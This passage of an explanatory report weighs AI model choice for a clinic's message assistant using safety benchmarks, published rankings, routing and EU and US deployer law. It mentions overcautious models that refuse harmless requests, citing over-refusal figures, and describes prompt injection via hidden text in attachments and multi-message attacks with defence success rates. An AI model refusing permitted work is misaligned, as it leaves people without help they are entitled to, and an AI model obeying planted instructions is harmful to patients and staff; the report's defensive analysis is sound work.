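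Yu and colleagues also estimate what one kind of failure might cost in money. They take GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on copyright requests in HarmBench and multiply it by rough figures for a medium-sized service:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Failure rate in the benchmark | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that are relevant attacks | 1% |
| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Queries per year | 3.6 million |
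| Damages per lawsuit | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. This corresponds to 0.43 lawsuits a year, so a failure rate below 1% can still be expensive. With very high damages, or a service with a million daily users, they estimate a cost 100 to 1,000 times as large. Only the first of the five factors comes from a safety benchmark. If a tenth as many infringements reached court, the cost would also fall to a tenth, a bigger change than many buyers would get by switching models. The calculation is more useful for finding which guess affects the cost most than for setting a budget.

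The right estimate also depends on who will use it. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. They estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. They assume that 59% of the teenagers use OpenAI's service and 3% use Anthropic's, a ratio of nearly 20 to 1. Dividing by those shares makes the estimated harm per user about 30% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Claude Sonnet 5. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first needs the total, but a school choosing a chatbot needs the figure per user, because it will have the same number of pupils whichever model it picks.

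That trial also shows how to turn a ranking of harms into numbers. Experts gave its four levels of severity the values 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the most serious level counts ten times as much as the second mildest. The clinic's doctors and nurses could assign values in the same way to a missed emergency, a wrong dose, a privacy breach and a refusal.

Benchmark makers can't know how often each buyer will face an attack, but they should still include severity levels, which would help every buyer. The clinic has to estimate the attack rate itself. Its old messages are only a partial guide, because nobody had a reason to hide instructions for an AI in a leaflet before the clinic used one, and a nurse wouldn't have seen white text on a white background.

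A pilot gives better evidence. The clinic could run the assistant for a few weeks while nurses check every draft, and search all attachments for hidden text. If it finds no attacks in 4,000 messages, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate is about 0.75 per 1,000 messages, just low enough to support choosing A. But attackers may only start once they learn that the assistant exists, so the clinic should keep counting attacks after the pilot.

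Yu and colleagues also recommend a safety margin, because models are likely to fail more often in real use than in a benchmark. If the clinic tripled all three hijack rates as a margin, it would switch from A to B at 0.25 hostile messages per 1,000 instead of 0.75, and from B to C at about 2.3 instead of 7.

### Published rankings

A buyer without time for these calculations may use a public ranking, but every combined score already includes someone's judgement about how much each kind of failure matters. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, for example, combines five evaluations and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, because the harms it covers are serious.

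The weight given to refusing harmful requests can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model X refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 90% and answers 97%. With equal weights, Y leads by 93.5 to 89. If refusing harmful requests counts three times as much as answering harmless ones, X leads by 93.5 to 91.8. The two models tie when refusals have 68% of the weight.

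No fixed weighting suits every buyer, because the right one depends on how often attacks come. With the clinic's costs and one hostile message per 1,000, a percentage point on either the hijack rate or the wrongful refusal rate costs 2, so the two rates deserve equal weight. With 0.1 hostile messages per 1,000, wrongful refusals deserve ten times the weight of hijacks, and with 10, hijacks deserve ten times the weight of wrongful refusals. A heavy weight on refusing makes sense for the index's subjects, such as chemical weapons, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, but it would favour an overcautious model for a clinic that is rarely attacked.

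Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without the safety filters an operator might add. The open-weight results reflect what a determined attacker could do with a downloaded model. A hospital that runs an open-weight model behind its own filter faces a different risk, so the index may understate how safe that system is compared with a closed model.

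Microsoft's ranking leaves more of the weighting to the buyer. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) introduced it as a preview for customers of the company's service for building AI applications, now called Microsoft Foundry. A chart plots each model's quality against its attack success rate on HarmBench. The buyer can look for the safest model at a given level of quality, or set a minimum safety standard and look for the best-quality model that meets it. The chart also shows which models are worse than another on both measures.

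However, the safety measure in the chart covers harmful requests, including copyright violations, but not hijacking by planted instructions. It also leaves out wrongful refusals, so it can't reveal an overcautious model. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) looked at 44 models and found that the one with the lowest rate of harmful responses refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Liu acknowledges that no single public benchmark covers all of safety and that many are saturated, as HarmBench now is.

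Foundry also launched five rankings for particular purposes, and whether a high score is desirable depends on the ranking. Lower scores are safer on the three HarmBench rankings, while higher scores are better on the test of detecting hateful text. On the test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, a higher score means that the model contains more dangerous knowledge. A security laboratory might want such a model, but a school probably wouldn't.

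Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard gives half the weight to resisting attacks made in a single message and half to resisting attacks spread over a conversation. Cisco tests the models without added safeguards, according to Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced the leaderboard. A model that resists 95% of single-message attacks and 55% of longer ones gets the same score, 75%, as one that resists 75% of both. The first model is better against the clinic's supplement seller, who gets one try with a leaflet, but worse against the thief, who can send 20 messages. The label "excellent" can also mislead, because Cisco gives it to any score of 85% or more, and at 85%, 15% of attacks still succeed.

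The makers of these rankings have commercial interests in the subject. Microsoft sells access to the models it ranks, so its charts help customers choose from its own catalogue, but not decide whether to buy a model at all. Cisco sells security products and advises companies to add protections to the models it tests. NVIDIA, Microsoft and 24 other organisations, including model developers and security companies, supported Artificial Analysis's risk taxonomy, and industry partners identified the harms to test first.

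None of this shows that anyone altered a score. NVIDIA also releases open-weight models, and testing those without filters probably lowers their scores. The partners are more likely to have influenced what the index covers, since companies that sell models may agree more readily on nerve agents than on manipulation or bias. Cisco states in its disclaimer that users are solely responsible for their own assessment. A buyer can avoid much of the problem by ignoring the combined score and applying its own costs to the separate rates, wherever a ranking publishes them.

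### Choosing a model for each message

The clinic could use more than one model. A router is software that checks each request and sends it to one of several models. In principle, it could send routine questions to A and suspicious ones to C.

Bhatti and Vaddina tested this idea on published results for 44 models and 393 harmful requests. They trained a router on some of the requests and tested it on the rest. When the test requests came from categories missing from the training data, the single model that had performed best on the training data gave harmful responses to 11.3% of them, compared with 8.2% for the router.

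But in every test with the full set of models, the router sent all the new requests to a single model, so its advantage came from choosing that model slightly better. With only two models to choose from, it used both in 0.5% of trials. In each held-out group of categories, some model gave no harmful responses, so choosing in advance did 11.3 points worse than choosing in hindsight. This gap depended on the judge, and with only one of the two judges it fell to 1.2 points.

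Routing did better when the new requests came from the same categories as the training data, beating even the best single model chosen in hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 points. It may therefore help with ordinary messages, which change slowly, but less with attacks, because attackers have an incentive to try something new.

If the hostile text is in a file or web page that the model opens later, a router also has to choose a model before that text appears. On *AgentDojo*, Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that even a perfect router would reduce successful attacks by at most 2 percentage points. This is partly because one model in the data, the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already resisted nearly all the attacks. They acknowledge that the data can't show how well routing would work with several models that have different weaknesses.

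Adding a defence made a much larger difference. For GPT-4o, also an old model, the strongest defence reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack from 47.7% to 6.8%. The clinic should therefore treat each combination of model and defence as a separate candidate, since B with a good filter might do better than C without one.

A simple rule may work where a trained router doesn't. Suppose a tenth of the clinic's messages have attachments, one message in 1,000 is hostile, and all hostile text arrives in attachments. Sending messages with attachments to C and the rest to A would give a loss of about 32 per 1,000, compared with 44 for B alone. But attackers can change their route. If half of them used the message box instead, the loss would rise to about 42, erasing almost all the benefit. The clinic would also have to test, pay for and update two models.

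### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The law can rule out some uses of AI or make them more expensive, but the main rules for organisations that use AI ("deployers" in the EU's AI Act) don't set a maximum failure rate or specify which model to buy. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The strictest rules, for "high-risk" systems, apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

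The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced this postponement, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Under the same regulation, every deployer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but deployers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Transparency rules, including duties to inform users and to mark some AI-generated content, have applied since 2 August, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

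Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as high-risk, so a bank's lending assistant may well qualify. An assistant that drafts replies for a nurse is less clearly high-risk. But the Act's list also includes emergency patient triage, so a clinic should take legal advice before letting its assistant sort patients by urgency.

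The European Commission's *Article 26* will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

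New rules on automated decisions take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. Both cover health care, lending, housing, education and employment. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that Colorado's law applies when a system's output plays more than a trivial part in a decision and affects the outcome, with no exemption for small organisations or nonprofits. The deployer must give notice beforehand. After an unfavourable decision, it must explain the system's role and let the person ask how to correct inaccurate data.

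California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A nurse who approves every draft refill decision without reading it would not count as involved.

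Colorado's detailed rules were still a draft in late October. The state attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement doesn't bind the office in future. A deployer in Colorado should therefore plan for the January date.

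Logs are worth keeping even where the law doesn't require them, because they can help estimate the missing attack rate. At 100 messages a day, six months of logs would cover about 18,000 messages. If a careful search found no attacks among them, the 95% upper limit on the attack rate would be about 0.17 per 1,000 messages, well within the range where A is the best choice.
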